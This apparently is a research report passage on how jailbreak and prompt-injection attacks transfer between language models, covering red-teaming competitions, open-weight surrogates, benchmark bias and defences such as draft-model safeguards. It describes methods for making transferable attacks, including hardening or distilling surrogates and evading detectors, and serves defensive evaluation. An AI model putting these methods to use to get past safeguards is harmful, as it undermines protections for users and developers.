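TRAP also contains hints that robustness varies on more than one scale. Social proof (telling the agent that others have already done something) and appeals to consistency accounted for the most successful attacks on GPT-5, while appeals to authority accounted for the most on DeepSeek-R1. Some of that difference could be chance, since there were only 80 successes on GPT-5, spread over seven techniques.

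### What each rival explanation adds

If robust models rely on features that all models share, attacks found on them should work better on any target. Unlike the threshold account, this explanation predicts an advantage even when researchers count every attack and spend the same effort on each source. Slightly robust image classifiers fit the prediction well. Springer's best one raised the success rate of targeted attacks on convolutional networks from 43% to 73%. Strongly robust classifiers don't fit it at small budgets, where Djilani and colleagues found that standard surrogates did 35 points better than robust ones against a standard target.

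Djilani's team suggests that standard models share weaknesses that attacks made on standard surrogates exploit and that robust models mostly lack. If so, many standard models share features that robust models don't use. The idea that robust models rely on universal features would then hold only within a limit, like the one Springer's team proposed for heavy adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues offer a version of the idea that would also explain why thresholds work as well as they do. They studied purifiers, defences that clean an image before a classifier sees it. Attacks built through one purifier got past eight others 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of 4/255. But attacks built through weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones. A weak purifier leaves many pixels open to attack, so the attack can depend on changes that a stronger purifier smooths away. A strong purifier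 leaves fewer pixels open, and weaker purifiers may leave most of the same pixels open, in which case attacks built through the strong purifier would also work on the weaker ones. All the purifiers in the test fed the same undefended classifier, which probably helped the attacks transfer.

Search effort explains why some attacks are stronger than others. If people stop improving an attack once it works, the transfer asymmetry should be larger than it would be if attacks on both models came from a shared pool. It was larger for Opus and Qwen3 VL in the 2026 competition, though the mix of scenarios may account for some of the excess.

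This explanation also predicts that attacks will transfer upward more often if attackers keep going after their first success. Carlini and Wagner's early experiment fits this prediction, since their attacks transferred upward once they fooled the source model by a wide enough margin. However, the defence they beat was weak, and nobody has run the equivalent test in a red-teaming competition. Search effort explains little about the image studies, because the attack program ran for a set number of steps whether or not it had already succeeded.

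If similarity drives transfer, attacks should transfer well in both directions between related models and poorly in both directions between unrelated ones. The evidence for this explanation is strong. Chang's team found that vulnerability to jailbreaks correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run and at 0.779 between models trained on different data. Squaring these correlations shows that one model's vulnerability predicts about 97% of the variation in the other's in the first case and 61% in the second. A common scale of attack strength could explain roughly that 61%, but all of these models had the same architecture and similar safety training, so less closely related models may share less.

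Similarity between the source and target models can't produce an asymmetry by itself, but it can hide one when the weak source is much more like the target than the robust source is. This is one possible explanation for the results on standard image targets.

If attacks are tailored to a particular defence, they should work best against that defence and poorly against other robust models. The attacker that Shilov's team trained on GPT-5.6 Luna matches this prediction, since it never beat Llama with SecAlign. The attacks found on Opus don't, because they worked at least 44% of the time on every other model, including those from other developers.

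The difference may come from how people and programs search for attacks. A program trained to attack one model adapts to whatever works on that model, while a human competitor starts with tricks that have worked before and may have already tried them on several models. If so, the Opus attacks are general partly because of the attackers' habits, and an automated attacker with access only to Opus might find much narrower ones.

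For agents, differences in strength and uneven search effort probably explain most of the asymmetry, though the role of attacks reused from easier models is the main uncertainty. These factors don't fully explain the asymmetry for image classifiers, where similarity between models with the same kind of training also has a large effect. Slight robustness in the source model also seems to help attacks on image classifiers transfer, for reasons unrelated to keeping only the successful attacks.

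### An analysis that could separate the explanations

A researcher with a full matrix could test these explanations together:

1. Run every attack several times on every model, including attacks that failed on their source.
2. Estimate a strength for each attack and a robustness for each model. Leave out each attack's results on its own source, where a success may be the reason it is in the set.
3. Compare the estimated strengths of attacks from robust and weak sources.
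4. Subtract the predicted success rates from the real ones and look for patterns in what remains.

If the fit predicts that attacks from one model will work on another 50% of the time and they work 80% of the time, the remainder is 30 points. The explanations differ in where they expect such remainders:

| Explanation | Estimated strengths | What remains after the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths and thresholds only | Higher for robust sources only when the set leaves out failed attacks | Only noise |
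| Features shared by all models | Higher for robust sources, even with failed attacks and equal effort | Only noise |
| Search effort | Higher for robust sources, until attackers put more work into attacks on weak models | Only noise |
| Similarity | No difference by robustness | Extra transfer between related models, in both directions |
| Fit to a defence | No general advantage for robust sources | Extra transfer only to models with the same defence |

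If the direction itself mattered, attacks would transfer from robust models to weak ones more than the fit predicts from attack strength, model robustness and similarity. None of the studies so far has shown this.

Chang's team did something close to the last step by removing the effects of template and request. They estimated the template effects separately for each model, which removed more than a single strength per template would, and related models still agreed much more closely than unrelated ones. That supports the similarity explanation, but it can't test the effect of a robust source, because nobody developed the templates on those models.

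Noise can look like a pattern, so the researcher also needs to know how large a leftover pattern to expect by chance. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) shows one way to estimate this, using answers from 6,245 people to questions about computer tasks. It fits a Rasch-type model, simulates new answers from it, and measures the largest leftover pattern in both sets. The result was about 1.6 for the real answers and averaged 1.2 for the simulated ones, so something besides ability and difficulty influenced the real answers.

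The person-fit statistic that Fonseca Rivera's team used, which flags models that fail easy items but pass hard ones, could also help identify agents that escape attacks through incompetence. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, may escape an injection because it loses track of what it is doing. If so, it should resist some weak attacks and fall for some strong ones, depending more on the task than on the attack. A poor fit would suggest that its low ASR doesn't measure resistance.

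The best existing data for the full analysis come from the 2026 competition, where reruns of the attacks on 15 models gave about 39,000 results. But the organisers ran each attack only once per model and kept only attacks that had succeeded somewhere, so the data can't separate the effects of shared features from those of search effort. The recorded sources may also be wrong where participants reused attacks.

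Fifteen models are also too few to estimate a separate slope for each attack. Fonseca Rivera's team found that slopes could be unstable even with 192 models. The 25 AdvBench items with the steepest slopes in one half of the models kept only 28% of that steepness in the other half, until the team added statistical constraints. It is more realistic to estimate slopes for groups of attacks, such as those from one source or based on one template. The analyst could then let the effect of each group vary between models, much as *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) does for the language and format of a jailbreak.

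## Choosing which model to red-team

Attacks found on a robust model work on more models than those found on a weak one, but each takes far more attempts to find. Whether they are worth the extra attempts depends on what the red team wants to learn.

| Aim | What to attack |
|---|---|
| Find flaws in one product | The product itself, with its defences switched on |
| Find flaws that many models share | The most robust models available, after rerunning any attacks already collected |
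| Build a benchmark that lasts | A range of models, with extra effort on the robust ones |
| Compare models fairly | Every model in the comparison, with equal effort on each |

### What a successful attack costs

Gray Swan's 2026 competition allows a rough calculation. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or one in 200, and in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or one in 12. Attacks found on Opus worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. A red team looking for flaws in a weaker model such as Gemini could therefore expect the following from 100 attempts:

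attack Opus and reuse the successes: 100 × 0.5% × (44% to 81%) = 0.2 to 0.4 successes

attack Gemini directly: 100 × 8.5% = 8.5 successes

The comparison is slightly biased against using Opus, because its transfer rates come from reruns, while many direct successes on Gemini would fail on a second try. But even if only half of those worked again, attacking Gemini directly would still produce at least ten times as many successful attacks as transferring them from Opus.

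Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the figures should scale to larger budgets. But the number of attempts needed per success, 200 on average, differed greatly between scenarios. If participants spread their roughly 12,000 attempts evenly over the 37 main scenarios, they needed about 70 attempts per success in the 13 where they beat Opus, and had no successes in about 7,800 attempts on the other 24. A red team that needs a flaw in one particular scenario may therefore find none by attacking Opus.

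The calculation also leaves out the reuse of attacks on other models. The team reran the attacks on 14 models besides Opus. At transfer rates of 44% to 81%, an attack found on Opus would work on about 6 to 11 of them. That makes 3 to 6 successes per 100 attempts on Opus, and the reruns take little extra work.

Attacks found on Gemini can also be reused, and the same effort produces 17 times as many as on Opus. They need to transfer to a third model only 3% to 5% of the time to match the yield from Opus. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL, another weak model, transfer well above that rate to vulnerable models but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus. If Gemini's attacks transfer similarly, Opus is the better source only when the third model is also robust.

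### Testing one product

A company testing its own product should attack the whole system rather than the model alone. Dziemian's team asked providers to switch off any filters they normally run alongside their models, so the competition's attack success rates don't describe products that use such filters. Settings also matter, since the rerun attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it.

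Running a fixed set of old attacks against the product is a useful first check but a poor substitute for developing new attacks against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence, mainly with programs that revise an attack based on the system's response, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

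A low transfer rate therefore can't show that a product is secure.

The adapted attacks had generous computing budgets and sometimes saw a detector's confidence scores, so the study shows that these defences can fail but not how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to break them. A company's own red team has these advantages and should use them. Knowing how one defence worked raised the success rate against it from 76% to 95%. People are also still worth hiring. In a competition with over 500 entrants, the participants collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while automated search succeeded on 69%.

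### Looking for flaws that many models share

The most robust model is a good place to start, but a red team has to find it by measurement, because newer and more capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, the attack success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Nano's low rate may partly reflect incompetence. Across the 13 models in the competition, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a test of hard science questions was only -0.31, which could easily be chance.

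A robust model can also have a weakness of its own. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models. GPT-OSS-120B was unusually robust. The attacks succeeded against it 9% of the time on average, and half never worked, but one worked 82% of the time. Such a result may be weak evidence about other models, so the red team should rerun the attack on several unrelated models before treating the weakness as shared.

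Teams that already have a collection of attacks should try those first. Only about 1% of the competition's attacks on models other than Opus and Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus, so each success takes roughly 90 or more reruns. But a program can do the reruns, whereas people needed about 200 attempts to find a new attack. Any old attack that works on Opus has also worked on a weaker model, which makes it useful for finding shared flaws.

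### How a benchmark's sources bias it

Benchmarks built from successful attacks tend to make robust models look safer than they are, because most of the attacks were found on weak models. Of the 2,679 attacks in the competition's benchmark, 344 were found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 on Opus. Only 2.5% of all the attacks worked on Opus. If each of the 13 source models were weighted equally, the figure would be at least 5%.

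Most of that increase would come from giving more weight to Opus's own attacks, which introduces a bias in the other direction. Those attacks are in the set because they succeeded against Opus once. A model that wasn't in the competition has an advantage because no such attacks are counted against it.

We can check the size of this advantage for Google's models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. Even if all 344 attacks originally found on Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, the other attacks would have worked on it 37% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement on this set is therefore mostly real, though it may be smaller against new attacks.

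The bias can extend to related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined language tests that researchers had made harder by using one model to filter the questions. These tests could be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model, and the choice of filtering model changed the rankings. Attack benchmarks probably have the same problem, since models from one developer often share weaknesses.

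Publishing results separately for each source would let readers see these effects. A fairer overall score would weight sources equally and leave out attacks found on the model being tested, and perhaps those found on closely related models.

A lasting benchmark also needs attacks that still work on the best models. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL are already nearly useless for measuring Opus. But red-teaming Opus alone yields too few attacks, from too few scenarios, so the attacks should come from a range of models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used a small group of models to generate and select its prompts, and found that information from several models made the benchmark more effective.

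Even a well-chosen set of attacks will go out of date as developers learn to block them, so Gray Swan planned quarterly updates. But scores from different quarters won't be directly comparable unless some attacks stay the same.

### Comparing models fairly

To find out which of two models is more robust, a red team should attack both directly, with the same effort and rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats direct and transfer attacks as different conditions. If transferred attacks work on one model 5% of the time and direct attacks work on another 20% of the time, the first model isn't necessarily more robust.

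The number of tries must match too. Chouldechova's team criticises a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second got only one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time.

Differences can also come from the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

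measured rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose half of the attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of the results correctly for both. On the first model, it counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The models look 14 points apart although they are equally robust, so evaluators should check the judge's errors separately for each model.

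Robust models pose a further problem because attacks on them rarely succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses how much evidence a test can provide when successes are rare. In the competition, the success rate was 0.5% for Opus and 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5. A red team would need about 4,700 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Real attempts aren't independent, since people reuse what works, so a red team would need more.

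Some of these choices matter less if everyone makes them the same way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) selects attacks from a taxonomy that groups them by how they work, and it describes its full procedure to give later evaluations a fixed point of comparison. Choosing attacks by type should also make a benchmark depend less on which models the attacks were found on.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

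The effort red-teaming takes depends on the attacker as well as the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model wrote jailbreaks for another. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept each attacker's best result from four attack methods.

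They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. To compare an attacker's score A with a target's score T, they converted both to log-odds:

capability gap = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(T / (1 − T))

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. The median fitted line across targets was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

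For an attacker that scores 60%, about as high as the best in the study, the line gives these predictions:

| Target's score | Capability gap | Requests that succeed within 25 tries | Tries per successful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 65% | 39 |
| 60% | 0 | 31% | 80 |
| 80% | -0.98 | 8% | 330 |
| 90% | -1.79 | 2% | 1,250 |

The last column assumes the attacker uses all 25 tries on every request. An attacker that stops after a success would need somewhat fewer.

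If the line holds, a red team that keeps using the same attacker will find stronger targets increasingly hard to break. The obvious remedy is a more capable attacker rather than a more capable judge inside the attack loop, because in a test with two attackers, the choice of judge made almost no difference to success within 25 tries.

The line is a rough guide at best. It leaves out four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. These exceptions are consistent with the weak link between capability and robustness in the competition. At gaps below -3.5, the line predicts success rates of about 0.1% or less, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that the observed rates didn't exceed 20%. Success rates were substantially higher on a second set of harmful requests.

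Training can also turn a weak model into a strong attacker, and its MMLU-Pro score won't reflect that. Shilov's team trained the small Llama 3.1 8B into an attacker that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna about a third of the time. Those attacks were prompt injections, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a red team can make up for a capability gap by training its attacker on the target.

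Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. They assume a human attacker has a fixed score of 89.8%. Real red-teamers learn new tricks and use AI tools, so they may remain effective for longer than forecast.

### Trying prompts on a weak model first

Defenders can use downward transfer too. If attacks made for a large model often work on a tiny one, the tiny model can serve as an alarm. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes such a system:

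1. A draft model with about 125 million parameters writes 20 answers to the user's prompt.
2. LlamaGuard 2, a safety classifier, checks each draft together with the prompt.
3. If more than 15% of the drafts look unsafe, the system refuses. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the main model.

Even if the attack works on the draft model only some of the time, a few unsafe drafts are a warning sign, because harmless prompts almost never produced them.

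In tests with three main models, the system reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with LlamaGuard given only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with LlamaGuard also given the main model's finished answer. Catching a jailbreak took about a second, whereas waiting for the main model's answer could take minutes. The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as LlamaGuard, but these were ordinary questions, and innocent questions about sensitive subjects might cause more false alarms.

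The averages combine attack methods with very different results. Prompts from GCG, which uses a model's gradients to optimise a string of text, transferred to the draft models up to 88% of the time, and the system cut missed attacks by 57% compared with checking the prompt alone. Prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves them through repeated small changes, mostly transferred less than 20% of the time, and the system cut missed attacks by only 7.7%.

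Low transfer is a problem because the system refuses only if at least four of its 20 drafts are unsafe. If each draft independently had a 20% chance of being unsafe, the system would catch the attack 59% of the time, but only 13% of the time if that chance were 10%. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless prompts.

An attacker who knows about the system could look for prompts that work on the main model and fail on the draft model. The paper argues that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different units, which complicates attacks that use both models' gradients. But it doesn't test such an attack, and the argument doesn't cover methods that need no gradients. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-free method to get past three of the four detectors they tested more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. An attacker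 might also succeed with a request too complicated for a tiny model to follow, since the draft model would then produce nothing for the classifier to flag.

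## Estimating the risk from open-weight surrogates

Anyone can download an open-weight model and practise attacks on it for as long as they like, unseen by the developer. One risk is open-to-closed transfer, where an attack developed on an open-weight model also breaks a closed one. Another is closed-to-open transfer, where an attack found on a closed model also breaks an open-weight one, whose downloaded copies the developer can't recall or reliably patch.

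On current evidence, transfer from closed models to open-weight ones is the larger risk. In the 2026 competition, attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time on every other model, including the four open-weight ones. Almost none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

### How much closed-to-open transfer adds

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that the developer of a closed model can respond to an attack by updating, restricting or withdrawing the model, and can see who is using it and for what. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a more robust version, but the old one stays vulnerable wherever someone still runs it.

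Closed-to-open transfer probably adds less danger than its high success rates suggest, because attackers often have easier options. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can run it themselves and bypass its safeguards. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% with one reusable bypass.

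Someone who wants to hijack an agent that runs on an open-weight model can download the model and test attacks on an exact copy. Attacks already found on closed models save the attacker that work. These attacks are most useful when the attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses and wants one attack that works on many.

### What zero successes can rule out

Dziemian and colleagues reran 276 attacks found on Qwen3 VL and report that 0% of them worked on Opus. The true rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently had a probability p of working, the chance that all n would fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

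(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 276 attacks, the bound is 3/276, or 1.1%. But the published 0% is rounded, and one attack may have succeeded, because 1/276 is 0.4%, which rounds to 0%. With one success, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.7%.

The bigger problem is that the attacks aren't independent. The team took at most nine from each scenario, so the 276 attacks came from 31 to 41 scenarios. Participants also reused templates. In the full set of successful attacks, the team found five families of near-identical attacks, four of which each came from a single person. If Opus resists one attack in a family, it will probably resist the others, so each extra copy adds little evidence.

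A standard correction replaces n with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attacks in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. This correlation is 0 if the attacks are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together.

| Assumption about the 276 attacks, with no successes | Effective n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
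| All independent | 276 | 1.1% |
| Groups of seven with a correlation of 0.5 | 69 | 4.3% |
| All attacks in a scenario succeed or fail together | 31 to 41 | 7% to 10% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from results that are all failures, so choosing between these rows requires judgement. Templates that span several scenarios could lower the effective sample size further.

Attackers can also choose which scenarios to attack. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios. At most 117 attacks in those 13 scenarios came from Qwen3 VL, nine per scenario, so the upper bound for those scenarios is at least 2.6%, even if the attacks were independent.

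Rates this low still matter if attackers can keep trying. An evaluator would need about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes to lower the upper bound to 0.1%.

### Why a low rate is only a lower bound on the risk

The 3/n bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample. People wrote those attacks to beat Qwen3 VL, and many probably stopped improving them once they worked. A determined attacker would use whichever method works best on the closed model, so the success rate of any one method is a lower bound on the attacker's success rate. Copying attacks from an unmodified open-weight model is among the simplest methods.

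Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants had more information than most real attackers. But the participants had no reason to make Qwen3 VL a better stand-in for Opus. The results can therefore overstate the risk from poorly informed attackers and understate the risk from well-prepared ones.

Even an unmodified surrogate can do much better than Qwen3 VL did. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, and tried the resulting text on other models. One version of their search favoured attacks that stayed effective when the search changed them slightly, and the other favoured attacks whose effect was sensitive to small changes.

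| Target | Stable attacks | Sensitive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 48.3% |

In the competition, only 1% of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates aren't directly comparable, because *JailBound* tested jailbreaks and the competition tested prompt injections. Some of the jailbreaks would also have worked without a surrogate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the starting prompts succeeded 21.4% of the time before any optimisation, about half the final rate. Still, attacks from a weak open-weight model sometimes work on closed ones.

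On the team's own prompts, the sensitive attacks succeeded slightly less often than the stable ones against the surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B (58.0% compared with 64.5%). But they transferred better to every target. An attacker or evaluator who keeps only the attacks that work best on the surrogate may therefore discard the ones that transfer better.

### Four ways to improve on an unmodified surrogate

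An attacker can harden the surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues found that using a robust surrogate made the best image attack on robust CIFAR-10 models 3.7 times as damaging. Shilov's mixed results with hardened language models suggest the gain may be smaller for text.

An attacker can also make the surrogate more like the target by distilling the target into it. Angell and colleagues raised the similarity of one pair of models from 0.28 to 0.42 this way. Most of the increase came early in training, so an attacker might need far fewer than the 52,000 answers the team collected.

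The evidence on combining surrogates is mixed. Schaeffer's team optimised one image on eight models at once and gained nothing against unrelated models. Yin's team trained an attacker on one model after another, which raised its success rate on GPT-5.6 Terra from zero to 1.9%. But the training models and the target all came from OpenAI, so a series of open-weight models would probably help less.

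Finally, the attacker can send a few queries to the target and rework whatever fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half of the time when they have ten attempts. A single-attempt test can therefore miss much of the risk, although the figure isn't specific to attackers who practised on a surrogate. Even failed attacks can be useful starting points, including the 95 that Gray Swan published because they hadn't worked on any closed model.

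None of these studies combined all four methods. Multiplying their gains would be guesswork because the gains may overlap and come from different kinds of model.

An open-weight model can also write the attacks. Wu's team trained a copy of Qwen2.5-14B on about 100,000 jailbreak examples and used it to produce the starting prompts for *JailBound*. Testing open-weight models only as surrogates would miss this use.

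### The surrogates available in late 2026

A more robust open-weight model should generally be a better surrogate for a robust closed one, though the evidence is stronger for image classifiers than for language models. CAISI had found DeepSeek's open-weight models more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading US models, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests that the gap has narrowed. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026.

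CAISI first tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model, so the ranking is tentative.

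CAISI attacked each model separately and didn't test whether the attacks that beat GLM-5.2 also work on closed models. That would be a valuable follow-up, because if attackers have to work harder to beat GLM-5.2 than Qwen3 VL, their attacks may also transfer better to Opus.

Struppek's team measured two compliance rates for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 99.4% rate, measured with a bypass, shows how easily someone running the model can misuse it. The bypass requires control over the model's output that a closed service can withhold, so this rate doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a poor surrogate. Its suitability as a surrogate depends on how well it resists attacks that an outsider could also use on a closed model. The 0.3% rate is only weak evidence of that resistance, because it comes from plain requests with no attack.

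A surrogate's similarity to the target may matter as much as its robustness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, performs worse on cyber tasks. A developer that trains an open-weight model on a closed model's answers may unintentionally make it a better surrogate for the closed model. An evaluator could test this by comparing the two models' answers to harmless questions.

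The use of open-weight models is hard to measure once people have downloaded them. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people run its models on their own computers. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. Wide deployment makes closed-to-open transfer more dangerous because it exposes more agents, but it matters much less for open-to-closed transfer, since an attacker needs only one copy to practise on.

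### What official bodies say

CAISI gives the most direct official statement on transfer in its summary of the 2026 competition, where it says that attacks transferred from more robust models to less robust ones and not the reverse. This suggests that weak, unmodified open-weight models pose little risk as surrogates, but it doesn't cover hardened or distilled ones. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI similarly argues that prompt-only tests give a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because someone who runs it can also remove its tendency to refuse.

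The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones on offensive cyber tasks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it puts the gap at four to seven months as of July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the gap as warning time before dangerous capabilities become available without a closed developer's protections. The gap is less useful for predicting when a robust surrogate will appear, because more capable models aren't reliably more robust.

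AISI also warns that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model after release. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. These warnings are mainly about misuse of the open-weight model itself, so they would still apply if no attack ever transferred to a closed model.

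Limiting how an open-weight model can be misused may do little to stop attacks found on it from transferring to other models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. That limits what an attacker can learn about hacking from a jailbroken copy, but attackers can still practise jailbreaks on it.

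### The security benefits of open weights

AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. Private hosting can improve security because it lets a hospital or law firm keep sensitive records on its own computers. Access to the weights also allows independent testing, as with GLM-5.2, and Angell's team needed it to measure how similarly models represent text.

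Defenders can use the same surrogates as attackers. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can use the attacks on open-weight models to find weaknesses that its own model shares.

The risk that open weights add is how much more attackers can do with them than without them. Without open-weight models, attackers could still practise on cheap closed ones, as Yin's team did with GPT-5 nano, but they would have no access to the weights, and the provider might notice and block them. An estimate that ignores closed models will overstate the risk that open weights add.

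Keeping open-weight models weak so that they make poor surrogates would leave their users exposed to attacks that already work, in exchange for an uncertain benefit to closed models. Angell and colleagues instead recommend protecting closed models by adding classifiers outside the model. They are concerned that safety training can't stop an attacker from distilling a better surrogate, and they say a developer can test and upgrade an external classifier separately.

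### A procedure for evaluators

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate how much open-weight surrogates help attackers break a particular closed model.

1. Define a successful attack, and set the attacker's computing budget and the number of queries allowed to the closed model.
2. Choose at least three unmodified surrogates: the open-weight model that best resists direct attack, the one most similar to the target, and a weak one for comparison.
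3. Make a hardened copy and a distilled copy of one surrogate. Develop attacks on each version with equal effort, then try developing attacks on several surrogates together.
4. Keep improving some attacks after their first success, and save some that work only occasionally on the surrogate.
5. Run every attack several times on the closed model, both with its usual filters and, if the developer agrees, without them.
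6. Give another attacker the same budget and the same queries to the closed model, but no open-weight models. The difference in success is the best estimate of what they add.

The evaluator should report how many attacks were developed as well as how many succeeded on the surrogate, because attacks with a high transfer rate may have taken months to develop. The evaluator should group related attacks by author, template and scenario, and calculate the upper bound from the effective sample size. Success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts would show how much repeated attempts help. If one method succeeds 8% of the time and the others 1%, the 8% should be reported separately, since an average would hide the attacker's best option.

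Several findings should change the estimate:

| New finding | Effect on the estimated risk to the closed model |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model resists direct attacks about as well as the closed one | Raise it provisionally, then repeat the test with that model as a surrogate |
| A hardened or distilled copy produces more successful attacks than the original | Raise the lower bound to the new rate |
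| The attacker without open-weight models does just as well | Lower the estimate of what open weights add, even if the total risk is high |
| Many unrelated attacks from several improved surrogates all fail | Lower it, but no further than the upper bound allows |
| The developer changes the closed model or its filters | Rerun the old attacks and develop some new ones |
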